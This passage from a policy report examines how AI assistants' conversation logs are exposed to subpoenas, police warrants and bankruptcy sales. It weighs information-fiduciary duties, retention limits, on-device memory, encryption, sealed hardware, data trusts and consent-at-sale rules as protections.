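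Part 2 can require a special court order because it covers only addiction programmes, whose records are easy to identify. An assistant's logs mix health information with recipes and homework. About a fifth of the conversations in Zaman and Hoque's study contained health data, but finding them required software. A provider that sorted chats this way would have to analyse every one, and some of its mistakes would leave health conversations unprotected. A legislature could apply notice requirements, limits on use and duties on buyers to every conversation without any sorting. The special order would work better in a separate health mode that users choose and that does not feed the general memory. ChatGPT Health does not currently work this way.

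## Would a fiduciary duty to users protect their data?

A doctor would owe her patients confidentiality even if Congress had never passed HIPAA, because she is a fiduciary, someone who must act loyally and carefully in another person's interest. Some American legal scholars want companies to owe similar duties to the people whose data they hold. One is Neil Richards, the ombudsman in the 23andMe bankruptcy, whose report asked the buyer to act in customers' best interests.

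### What a fiduciary owes

Lawyers, trustees, guardians and company directors are fiduciaries. The duty of loyalty forbids them to profit from their position at the expense of the person they serve, and the duty of care requires reasonable skill and attention. Many also owe a duty of confidentiality. A financial adviser who recommends a fund because it secretly pays her is disloyal even if the fund does well, while one who recommends a fund that later collapses may have done nothing wrong. TeachPrivacy notes that courts have no fixed list of these duties and can add others, such as honesty, to suit a relationship.

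An AI provider's obligations to its users come largely from terms it writes and can change. A fiduciary's duties don't depend on a promise, and a contract usually can't remove the duty of loyalty.

However, a duty of confidentiality limits only what a fiduciary may disclose voluntarily. It is not a privilege, which can defeat a court's demand. Accountants must keep their clients' papers confidential, but in *Couch v. United States* (1973) the Supreme Court let the tax authorities obtain a restaurant owner's records from her accountant.

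### From Facebook to chatbots

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the idea influential. His *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014) addresses a free speech problem. A stranger who learns a secret may have a First Amendment right to publish it, so a law restricting what companies do with data might be unconstitutional. A doctor has no general right to reveal what a patient told her, because she has accepted a relationship of trust. If online services have accepted such a relationship too, legislators can restrict them in the same way.

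Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, applied this to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. A researcher had persuaded about 300,000 people to take a personality quiz through their Facebook accounts. This gave him the profiles of some 87 million users, which he passed to the firm. Facebook asked for the data to be deleted but did not check that it was. Balkin argued that a fiduciary would have vetted its partners, audited them and recovered the data. He wrote that the duties must "run with the data", so that everyone who receives it is equally bound. He would still allow targeted advertising, because people expect it in return for a free service.

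Richards and Hartzog (2022) go further in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, arguing that companies should serve users' best interests because few people understand online services well enough to give useful instructions. They say companies should still obey clear instructions, so secretly keeping data after a user presses "delete" would be disloyal. Under their proposal, users could not waive the duty by clicking "I agree".

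The proposed duty covers only what the user has exposed to the company. A dating app would have to look after its users' romantic choices but would not have to remind them to brush their teeth. This limit is hard to apply to an AI assistant, because one person may ask it about dating, health and money.

The Data Care Act, a bill in Congress, would turn the three duties into law. Democratic senators introduced a version in December 2018, and Senator Brian Schatz introduced the latest on 18 December 2025 with 12 co-sponsors, none of them Republican, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570*. Modern Action lists its referral to a committee as the most recent step. The bill would protect private communications as sensitive data, according to PolicyRisk's *Data Care Act of 2025*. The FTC and state officials would enforce it, and companies could not avoid it by contract, according to Congress.wiki's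 *Data Care Act of 2025*.

In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, a short paper for a conference on conversational interfaces, Erickson (2026) bases the duty on an assistant's design. He argues that a company that builds an assistant to seem like a caring adviser should accept an adviser's responsibilities. Most of his examples concern advice. For example, he says an assistant recommending small-business loans should disclose that payday lenders fund the company behind it, and Grok should remind users who owns it when they ask about Elon Musk.

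The *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Valerie Foushee introduced in July 2026, uses fixed rules instead of a fiduciary duty. It forbids providers to tell users that their chat logs are confidential. This would keep providers from misleading users while courts can still demand the logs, but it would also help a litigant argue that users had no reason to expect confidentiality, as Judge Rakoff held in *Heppner*.

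| Proposal | Rules about data | Rules about advice and design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balkin | Keep it secure and confidential, and bind and audit everyone who receives it | No uses that people would find unexpected and abusive |
| Richards and Hartzog | Collect and keep only what serves the user, and bind later recipients by contract | No design that conflicts with users' interests |
| Data Care Act | Secure it, report breaches, and disclose it only to recipients who accept the same duties or are supervised | No use of data to harm users or take unfair advantage of them |
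| Erickson | No disclosure without explicit permission, except in extraordinary cases such as criminal investigations | Disclose conflicts of interest, admit uncertainty, and do not prolong conversations to the user's harm |
| People-First Chatbot Act | No sale of chat logs, deletion on request, and a five-year limit unless the law requires longer | No advertising based on chats, and no posing as a licensed professional |

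The People-First Chatbot Act is also the only one of the five with a specific rule on police demands. Officials would need a warrant under the federal wiretap statute, which generally requires them to show that ordinary investigative methods have failed or are unlikely to work. An ordinary search warrant does not require this. The rule covers demands by government entities, so a husband's lawyer in a divorce could probably still use a subpoena.

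A user cannot rely on judges to create the duty in the meantime. According to LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation, Not Common Law Duties*, no court had recognised an information fiduciary under the common law years after Balkin proposed the idea. The piece treats his idea as a model for legislation.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and Columbia law professor David Pozen made the best-known case against the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), using Facebook as their main example. Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and Khan and Pozen wrote in the introduction to an online *Symposium* on the article that "what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for shareholders". A duty to users would protect very little if it gave way whenever the two duties conflicted. If it took priority, it would destroy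 the advertising business, which Balkin did not intend.

A 2024 ruling on Meta gives some support to their view of corporate law. A shareholder with many other stocks argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company did to the wider economy, and so to his other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected the claim in *Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss* (Laster, 2024) because directors serve stockholders as investors in that company, not as owners of other stocks. Users have even less chance of using corporate law alone to make directors protect them.

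Khan and Pozen also find the comparison with doctors and lawyers misleading. Those professionals need private information to give individual advice, whereas Facebook could run its communications network without tracking anyone. Patients also broadly understand what they have agreed to, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know it classified their interests and traits.

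Khan and Pozen's broadest worry is that the duty would replace stronger measures. They blame the harm on Facebook's business model and market dominance, which a promise of loyalty would leave intact. A company could accept a mild duty, present itself as trustworthy and weaken the case for breaking it up or banning some practices outright. This worry is more plausible because Mark Zuckerberg had just appeared to endorse the idea, according to Open Markets Institute's *"Information Fiduciaries" Idea Won't Fix Platform Monopolies*. Khan and Pozen also thought the current Supreme Court would probably not give Balkin the First Amendment advantage he expected.

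### The replies

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2020) argues that a duty to users would be compatible with directors' duties to shareholders. Delaware law requires directors to seek profit within the law, and they can be liable if they deliberately make the company break it, even if doing so is profitable. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply. Asset managers already owe duties to both clients and shareholders without the crisis that Khan and Pozen predict.

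This resolves the legal conflict but not the financial one. A company can obey a duty grudgingly and look for its limits. Richards and Hartzog accept that the duty would cost shareholders money, and compare the duty to the federal minimum wage. They also argue that Congress can both impose a duty of loyalty and break up dominant companies.

Serwin, Richards and colleagues (2026) argue in *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* that corporate law already requires directors of companies that depend on personal data to ensure that its use is lawful and can survive foreseeable changes in the law. But directors owe this duty to the corporation, so a user could not enforce it.

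The comparison with doctors and lawyers suits AI assistants better than it suits Facebook. An assistant gives individual answers, and it cannot plan meals for a woman with diabetes unless it knows about her condition. Many users also pay for it. But OpenAI personalises ads for some American users, and providers gain from training models on chats, so the conflict of interest remains. Robbins also objected to treating an assistant like a lawyer for privilege, because it has no licence to lose. Balkin would impose narrower duties on digital companies than on professionals, which partly answers that objection.

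The fear that a fiduciary duty would displace stronger laws is harder to assess, because Congress has passed neither the duty nor the stronger laws. A drafter can reduce the risk by combining the duty with fixed rules. In *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty*, Hartzog and Richards (2022) propose doing this in five areas, including how companies collect data and personalise their services.

### When a litigant or the police want the data

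A lawyer who receives a subpoena for a client's file must obey the courts, but she cannot simply send the file. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, and its Formal Opinion 473 (2016), she has to try to tell the client and ask whether he wants to contest the demand. If she can't find him, she must raise every reasonable objection herself. If a judge orders her to comply, she may reveal only what is necessary and should seek a protective order. Trustees must also answer a valid subpoena, though they generally have to keep a beneficiary's affairs confidential when disclosure would harm the beneficiary.

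Suppose a provider owed the same duties to the wife who told ChatGPT about her drinking. When her husband's lawyer subpoenaed two years of her conversations, the provider would have to notify her and give her time to object. If she missed the email, it would have to object for her and try to limit the demand to chats relevant to the children. The judge might well let the husband have those, but not her questions about her job or her sister. OpenAI already says that it will notify users where it legally can and that it may object. The duty would require it to object, and would let her sue if it did nothing.

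California already requires something similar of banks. In *Valley Bank of Nevada v. Superior Court* (1975), the California Supreme Court held that a bank must take reasonable steps to notify a customer, and give him a fair chance to object, before disclosing his confidential information in a lawsuit. OpenAI directs civil litigants to courts in California, so a user could argue there that the same principle protects her chats.

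A duty to object would achieve less against the police. In 2013 the Manhattan district attorney obtained 381 warrants for Facebook accounts while investigating disability fraud, and the judge barred Facebook from telling the users. Facebook had no fiduciary duty to them but challenged the warrants anyway. It lost, partly because the judge held that it could not assert its users' Fourth Amendment rights. It then handed over the data, and prosecutors charged 62 of the 381 people. In 2017 New York's highest court ruled that Facebook had no right to appeal. The same year, a federal judge in Seattle let Microsoft challenge gag orders on free speech grounds but did not let it argue that the searches violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights.

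Balkin argued that if a provider were a fiduciary, users could reasonably expect it to keep their secrets, and courts might then require a warrant. *Chatrie* left open whether chats differ from the bank slips in *Miller*, and a fiduciary duty could help users show that they do. But *Couch* shows that a professional's duty of confidentiality does not guarantee that courts will require a warrant. The Supreme Court held that a restaurant owner could expect little privacy in papers she had given her accountant, because she knew that much of their contents had to go on her tax return. That reason does not apply to a chat about an illness.

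A fiduciary duty would have done little to keep the 20 million ChatGPT logs from being produced, since OpenAI already objected and lost. It could have limited how OpenAI used the logs in its own defence. The Model Rules let a lawyer reveal confidences to defend herself against certain claims, but only as far as reasonably necessary. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could still tell the court how many verbatim reproductions its expert had found, but it could not quote a user's private chat unless its defence reasonably required it.

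Loyalty to a user can also conflict with other people's safety. The Model Rules allow a lawyer to reveal a confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, but most states do not require it. A provider that owed users a similar duty would need the same exception. Without it, users could sue the provider for reporting a threat, while victims could sue if it did not.

### When a law firm closes

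Lawyers cannot sell client files to just anyone. Under Model Rule 1.17, a lawyer who is leaving practice can sell her whole practice, or a whole field of it, but only to another lawyer or law firm. She must write to every client about the proposed sale. Clients can collect their files or take them to someone else, but their consent is presumed if they do not respond within 90 days of receiving the notice. If she cannot reach a client, only a court can authorise the transfer. A prospective buyer may not inspect a client's file without the client's consent, whereas OpenAI's and Perplexity's policies let the companies disclose personal data to prospective buyers during due diligence.

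If a lawyer dies or disappears and nobody takes over the practice, a court can appoint another lawyer to inventory the files and protect the clients' interests. The Association's model disciplinary rules forbid that lawyer from disclosing a file's contents without the client's consent, except as needed to carry out the court's order.

When two law firms merge, the sale rule does not normally apply, so clients may not get the 90 days. But the merged firm owes them the same duties as before, and any client can leave and take her file. Users of an AI assistant may likewise not get notice when someone buys the company's shares, and they have neither of those protections.

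Under Rule 1.17, the training-data firm could not have bought Lantern's logs, because it was not in the business of serving users. The rival assistant company could have bought them after Lantern wrote to every user and waited 90 days. Richards asked for more protection than this at 23andMe, where he wanted a user's silence to count as a refusal. Lantern might run out of money within the 90 days, so a bankruptcy judge would need the power to shorten the period.

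### Would the duty bind a trustee and a buyer?

A bankruptcy trustee is already a fiduciary, but for the estate and its creditors. The managers of a company in Chapter 11 have largely the same responsibilities. Their job is to get a good price, and honoring a user's wish to keep her chats from a bidder may lower it. The conflict between users and shareholders that Khan and Pozen described is worse here, because the company is being sold and has no future reputation to protect.

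If legislators wrote the duty into law, Tuch's answer would apply in bankruptcy too. Congress requires trustees to manage a company's property according to valid state laws, though courts disagree about whether this requirement still applies when trustees are only selling the property off. In the 23andMe case, Judge Walsh held that section 363(b)(1) does not displace state privacy laws, which also helps users. A federal duty could settle the matter by expressly covering trustees.

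A duty that judges had developed case by case would be more vulnerable. A buyer could argue that only the old company had a relationship of trust with users, and that the sale "free and clear" left any claims with that company. Richards and Hartzog's "chain link" system of contracts could also fail in a bankruptcy. The Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company reject many contracts it has not finished performing, which usually leaves the other side with a claim for damages that the company may never pay in full.

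Trust law offers stronger protection. If a trustee managing a family's money goes bankrupt, her creditors cannot take that money, because the law excludes the family's beneficial interest from her estate. A legislature could declare that a provider holds conversation logs and memories in trust for users. Under such a law, Lantern could have sold only its own limited rights in them. But lenders value the data partly because they can recover money from it, so small providers might pay more to borrow.

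Outside bankruptcy, Delaware courts generally require directors who are selling control of a company to seek the best price. The highest bidder could be one that planned to mine users' chats. If a fiduciary duty to users still bound the company after the sale, the bidder could not lawfully mine the chats and would have no reason to pay for the chance. The directors could then take the best lawful offer without failing shareholders or users.

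### Wording that would help

A general duty to act in users' best interests would leave judges to work out most of this over many years. A statute could instead provide that:

- Before a provider discloses a user's conversations or memories in a civil case, it must send her the demand and wait 14 days for her to object. For a government demand, it must notify her as soon as the law allows.
- The provider must contest any demand that is broader than its purpose requires, including a demand to identify unknown users, and may assert the user's rights as well as its own.
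- It must disclose as little as the demand permits and label any memory that its software inferred.
- It may not consent to disclosure on the user's behalf merely because it received her message.
- Anyone who obtains control of the provider or the records, including a trustee, lender or buyer, owes users the same duties, and no contract or change of terms can remove them.

The second provision would address the problem Facebook faced in New York, although Congress would have to grant the right to object in federal cases. The provision would be inexpensive for now. If a lawyer charging $500 an hour spent ten hours on each of the 146 government requests for conversations that OpenAI received in the first half of 2026, the total would be $730,000. Civil subpoenas could multiply that cost if courts held that the Stored Communications Act does not cover AI assistants.

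The fourth provision would close the loophole in that Act that allows disclosure with the recipient's consent. A provider that received messages on the user's behalf could not disclose them by claiming to be the recipient.

The fifth provision needs a remedy that works before a sale closes. Richards and Hartzog argue that a breach of loyalty is itself a legal injury, so a user could sue in federal court without proving she lost money. But a claim against an insolvent provider may be worth only a few cents on the dollar, and a buyer may already have trained a model on her chats. Users and state attorneys general should be able to ask the bankruptcy judge to block or modify the sale.

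## Would it help to change who holds the data, and for how long?

Even if a provider owed its users a duty of loyalty, it would still have their conversations on its servers, where a court could order it to produce them and a bankruptcy trustee could offer them for sale. Custody rules are meant to reduce how much data can be demanded or sold. They cover who holds the data, for how long, in what readable form, and what happens when the holder changes.

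### Google's location data

Google has already tried changing who holds its users' location data and for how long. Police used to send it thousands of geofence warrants a year, while Apple, which did not store such data, received 13 in the first half of 2022, according to Tech Newsday's *Google dumps location data to reduce "geofence warrant"s*.

At first Google fought the warrants one by one. Google (2026) told the Supreme Court in its *Chatrie* brief that it had objected to more than 3,000 since 2022. The police never replied to over 2,500 of those objections. One warrant that Google defeated in court covered more than 1,000 people attending funeral services at an Islamic centre in New Mexico.

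In December 2023 Google announced that users' phones, rather than its servers, would store their location records. It would encrypt any backups so that it could not read them, and the default retention period would fall from 18 months to three. By July 2025 Google had deleted the old records from its servers or moved them to users' phones, so it can no longer search them for anyone.

Keeping the record on the user's phone defeats a reverse warrant, because police with no suspect do not know whose phone to search. It protects someone they have already identified much less, since they can get a warrant for the phone and read the record there. The emptywheel blog post on Google's announcement, *Google Kills the Geofence Capability*, objected that investigators would lose evidence about the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

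After the change, Google may still collect locations through searches and other apps, as EPIC's *Bloomberg Law* (2023) notes. Other companies have not changed their practices, according to The Record's *Google urges Supreme Court to strike down geofence warrants as unconstitutional*. No law required Google to make the change, and EPIC's *Google's Location Data Policy Update* calls for binding rules because Google had failed to keep promises it made about location data in 2022.

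If OpenAI had kept conversation logs only on users' devices, it could not have found the man who asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q. But an assistant's model usually runs on a server, so moving its records to users' devices is harder than moving a map app's records.

### Keeping conversations for less time

The simplest rule is to make providers delete conversations sooner. Someone who has ten conversations a month leaves about 180 on the server if the provider deletes them after 18 months, which is Gemini's default. She leaves about ten if the limit is 30 days, and one if it is 72 hours. A husband's lawyer who subpoenas the provider two years after the drinking would get nothing from that time. A demand that arrives before the deletion can still get the conversations, and police can ask a provider to preserve an account's data while they apply for a warrant.

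A retention limit has to cover the memory store as well as the conversation log. Otherwise the provider would delete the conversation in which a user explained herself and keep the one-line note that she has depression.

Business customers can already get stricter terms. When a company connects its own software to OpenAI's models, OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires. Customers it approves can have their content left out of those logs, an arrangement known as zero data retention. The preservation order of May 2025, the one big test of this arrangement so far, did not cover customers whose contracts stopped OpenAI from storing their prompts.

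Some data may be kept even under zero data retention. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because it must report such material, according to its *Our commitment to zero data retention*. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask about metadata and safety signals too. The customer may also keep its own copy. For example, a therapy app could use OpenAI's models under zero retention and store every session on its own servers.

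The main drawback is weaker monitoring for abuse. One question about a company's network may be innocent, but 50 over a week may be preparation for a break-in, and software that doesn't keep the questions can't detect the pattern. In June 2026 Anthropic required 30 days' retention from business customers who wanted its strongest models, citing the growing potential for misuse. Customers objected, and by September it had dropped the requirement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a replacement, planned for introduction in phases from the autumn, that lets customers store the monitoring data in cloud systems they control. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, OpenAI's version is meant to detect patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's systems or under encryption keys the customer holds.

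Ordinary users did not get this choice. In June, Anthropic told people on its Free, Pro and Max plans that the change did not affect them because it already kept their chats for safety purposes. If automated monitoring can work without the provider storing a bank's prompts, it could presumably work without storing an individual user's, though millions of people could keep the data only on their own devices.

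### Memory on the user's device

Suppose the assistant app kept its notes in a file on the user's phone. When the woman with diabetes asked for a restaurant, the phone would pick out the note about her diagnosis and send it with her question. The provider would delete both once the model had answered, so it would have the note for only a few seconds and would have no memory store to sell. But the provider would also have to stop logging prompts, or the diagnosis would remain on its server.

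If the model runs on the user's phone or laptop, no data has to leave the device. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, find AI features that run entirely on the device less concerning, but note that some need more computing power than a phone has. People can already run smaller open models on their own computers, but the quality is somewhat lower, and the strongest models are not available that way.

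Storing an assistant's memories on the user's device has its own risks. A user who loses her phone loses the memories unless she has a backup. If she wants the same memories on her laptop, she needs a copy on a server, though that copy can stay encrypted. Police can seize the phone, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand what is on it. Many of the chats that have reached American courts came from users' devices, so storing memories there would not have kept those chats out.

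It would still change who receives the demand. The wife in the custody dispute would know about it and could ask a judge to narrow it.

### Why encryption stops at the model

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end of a conversation have the keys, so WhatsApp can deliver a message without being able to read it. An assistant provider can store old conversations in a similar way. The user's device creates a key, encrypts each chat, and sends the server a copy that the provider cannot read.

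Proton, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail, promises in *Lumo* that chats saved with its assistant "can only be decoded and read on your device" and that the company keeps no logs. Confer, an assistant from Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the messaging app Signal, also encrypts chats with a key that stays on the user's device, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*.

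Encryption becomes a problem when the assistant has to answer, because a language model turns words into numbers and does arithmetic on them, and properly encrypted text looks like random noise. Techniques for calculating on encrypted data exist, but Schneier calls them expensive and esoteric in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) found in *Mind the Trust Gap* that existing privacy methods either made the answers worse or ran several orders of magnitude slower. A five-second reply would take 83 minutes if it ran a thousand times slower.

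Encrypting the archive protects past chats. During a new chat, the user has to trust the provider not to record the text while the model reads it, and a court can order the provider to start recording. In 2021, a Swiss order made Proton log the IP address of a French climate activist who used its email service, although it did not normally keep such logs. Proton could not read the activist's encrypted messages, but an assistant's server has to read the prompt.

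### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing tries to close this gap. The provider processes the text inside a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer chip designed so that even the people who run the server cannot look inside. Meta first used it in WhatsApp to summarise messages, and Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) made the feature optional. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which applies the design to whole conversations with its assistant. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how it works:

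1. The phone contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay knows who the user is but can't read the message. Meta receives the encrypted message but does not learn who sent it.
2. The phone asks the chip to prove which code it is running. If the code doesn't match the version that Meta has publicly logged, the phone sends nothing more.
3. The phone and the enclave agree on a temporary key, and the phone encrypts the prompt with it.
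4. The enclave decrypts the prompt, the model writes a reply, and the enclave encrypts the reply, sends it back and erases both from its memory.

Apple has used a similar design for its AI features since 2024. Confer uses one because somebody has to operate the server the model runs on (heise online, *Confer*). The Brave browser added one to its assistant, Leo, in October 2026, but only for a single model (Sudhanshu K, 2026, *Brave adds end-to-end encryption for Leo AI chats*).

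The weak points of Meta's system are its hardware, code and relay. Before launch, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. One would have let someone who controlled the server feed the enclave false information about its hardware and read protected memory. Meta fixed all eight, but Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that sealed hardware is not a "silver bullet". Another auditor, NCC Group, noted that Meta could identify users if it colluded with the relay. Researchers have also read secrets from enclaves by attaching equipment to a server's memory. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, the technologist who blogs as dkg calls the approach unreliable against an operator as powerful as Meta, and would keep any AI in private chats on the users' own machines.

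These weaknesses matter more to someone who fears a government or the company itself than to someone worried about a divorce lawyer. A subpoena covers records the provider has or can readily get, and a judge in a custody case is unlikely to make Meta attack its own servers.

To get this kind of privacy, the user has to give up the assistant's memory of her. Each Incognito Chat starts from nothing and disappears when she leaves it. Christakis and Swire suggest that her phone could store the memory instead.

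It also deprives other people of evidence. Software inside the enclave can refuse a dangerous request, direct a suicidal user to help or block someone who keeps trying to get around the rules, but Meta never finds out. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used such a system, Meta could not have warned the police, and her victims could not have obtained her conversations from the company. Christakis and Swire expect such victims' suits to depend on how the company designed its safeguards, since it would have no record of what it knew. A suit like that would be little help to parents who want to read what an assistant told their son the night he died. A copy on his phone, encrypted with his key, might let them read it without letting Meta do so. The effect on child abuse reports would probably be smaller, because most of Anthropic's reports come from uploaded images and Incognito Chat accepts only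 text.

### Britain's demand to Apple

A government can also act against a system that lets only users unlock their data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection lets iPhone users hold the only keys to most of what they store in iCloud, including phone backups, photos and notes, though Apple still has the keys to mail, contacts and calendars. In early 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 that requires a company to remain able to help investigators. The notice applied to iCloud users anywhere in the world, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

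Apple had said that it would never build a back door. In February 2025 it instead stopped offering the feature to new British users, which appears to have satisfied the order (Martin 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*). Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice later that year and issued another aimed at British users. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* records that Apple's first legal challenge then ended because circumstances had changed. Apple brought a new one in 2026.

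On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirming this would harm national security. The judges have not decided whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, expects a hearing on that question in the first half of 2027. British customers who already use the feature will eventually have to turn it off, but Apple had not yet set a deadline, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

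If Apple loses, Britain could presumably make AI providers keep the ability to read chats too. Provisions like this can stop a company from offering future users chats it cannot read, though they cannot recover a conversation that nobody stored.

The United States has no direct equivalent. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 makes telephone companies build networks that police can tap, but it exempts "information services", which probably include AI assistants. In 2016 the FBI used a 1789 statute to demand that Apple write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the demand was lawful.

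A company may also drop a privacy protection on its own. Days before Meta announced Incognito Chat, it ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages and said few people had used it.

### A separate custodian, or a rival service

In a data trust, an independent organisation holds the records and has a legal duty to manage them for the users. If Lantern, the imaginary provider, had used one, the trust would have sent Lantern the relevant notes for each question, and Lantern would have deleted them after replying. When Lantern went bankrupt, its creditors could have sold the app and its contract with the trust, but not three million people's conversations.

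Subpoenas and warrants would still work. An opponent could serve the trust, or serve Lantern if its contract let it fetch the records on request. The trust would also need money and good security, and it could fail. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed an independent trust in 2018 for data from a district it planned to build in Toronto, but it abandoned the project in 2020. No major AI assistant appears to use such a trust.

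Export lets a user take her records to another service. ChatGPT users can already download theirs, and people donated such files to the study by Zaman and Hoque. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of data they provided. According to regulators' guidance, that right doesn't cover what a company inferred, so the copy would include a prescription the user mentioned but might not include a diagnosis the software guessed.

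Exporting only makes a copy, however, so the old provider keeps the original until she deletes it. An opponent in a lawsuit can also request the file on her laptop. Export is most useful before a sale, because she can leave with her history instead of having to accept the new owner or lose that history.

### Consent or deletion at a sale

A rule could require that when a company changes hands, the new owner gets only the data of users who have agreed to the transfer, and that everyone else's records are deleted. Neil Richards asked for something close to this in the 23andMe bankruptcy.

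However, most people do not answer emails from companies. If a third of Lantern's users agreed, the rival that bid $8 million for the business would receive one million users' records instead of three million. If the bid fell in proportion, creditors would lose over $5 million, though some of the price was for the app and the brand. Many of the users who did not reply would also be upset to find that the assistant no longer had their records.

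A less strict version would let the buyer store the records in encrypted form but not read, use or disclose a user's data until that user signed in and agreed. After a year, the buyer would delete any unclaimed records. Someone other than the buyer, such as the bankruptcy court's appointee, would have to hold the keys, or users would be relying on another promise. The rule should also cover share purchases, or the parties would use one to avoid it.

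### When deletion destroys evidence

A company may normally delete records on a regular schedule. The Supreme Court accepted in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that such policies are common and that managers may tell staff to follow them in ordinary circumstances. But once the company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep relevant records, even if its schedule calls for deleting them or a user asks it to.

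Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence that nobody can replace. A judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side, but can tell jurors to presume that the evidence was unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

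Google let employees' internal chats disappear after 24 hours while the games company Epic was suing it in an antitrust case. In 2023 the judge told the jury that it could infer the lost messages would have hurt Google. The duty to preserve evidence applies to users too. A wife who deletes her chats about drinking in an ordinary clear-out has done nothing wrong, but if she does it after her husband's lawyer writes to her about custody, she may be destroying evidence.

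Short retention therefore protects users least at the providers that are sued most, because those providers can nearly always expect another lawsuit. A court can order a provider to keep even data that would otherwise last only moments. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the file-sharing search site TorrentSpy to preserve data that passed through its servers' working memory, though the site had chosen not to log it. Sealed hardware would make such an order much harder to carry out without a public change to the code.

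A statute could reduce the conflict by letting a provider honour users' deletion requests during a lawsuit once it has set aside a small random sample with names removed. Plaintiffs could then still measure how often the assistant had done something. The OpenAI cases show that neither side would find the sample perfect. A person suing over her own conversations could require the provider to keep them.

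### Who could impose these rules

| Rule | Who could impose it | Relevant law in 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short retention | Provider's policy, contract, regulator or statute | A revised federal rule forbids keeping personal data collected online from children under 13 indefinitely |
| Zero retention | Mostly contract | None for consumer assistants |
| Device storage, encryption or sealed hardware | Provider's design, or statute | None requires it, and British notices can work against it |
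| Separate custodian | Contract or statute | An EU law of 2022 regulates neutral data intermediaries but makes nobody use one |
| Export | Provider's policy or statute | The EU right described above, and a Utah law on social media that took effect in July 2026 |
| Consent or deletion at a sale | Sale order, regulator's settlement or statute | No general US rule for assistants |

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots restricts companies from selling or sharing what users type. Maryland's privacy act, which took effect in October 2025, limits the collection of sensitive data to what is strictly necessary for the service a customer requests. But neither sets a deadline for deleting conversations with a general assistant. The People-First Chatbot Act, which is still a bill, would set a five-year limit. The proposed federal Don't Sell My DNA Act would require a bankrupt company to get consent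 before selling genetic data and to delete what it does not sell. Congress could write the same rule for conversations.

Regulators can act without a new law when a provider breaks a promise. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely. The Commission also alleged that Amazon kept transcripts of what children said when their parents asked it to delete the recordings.
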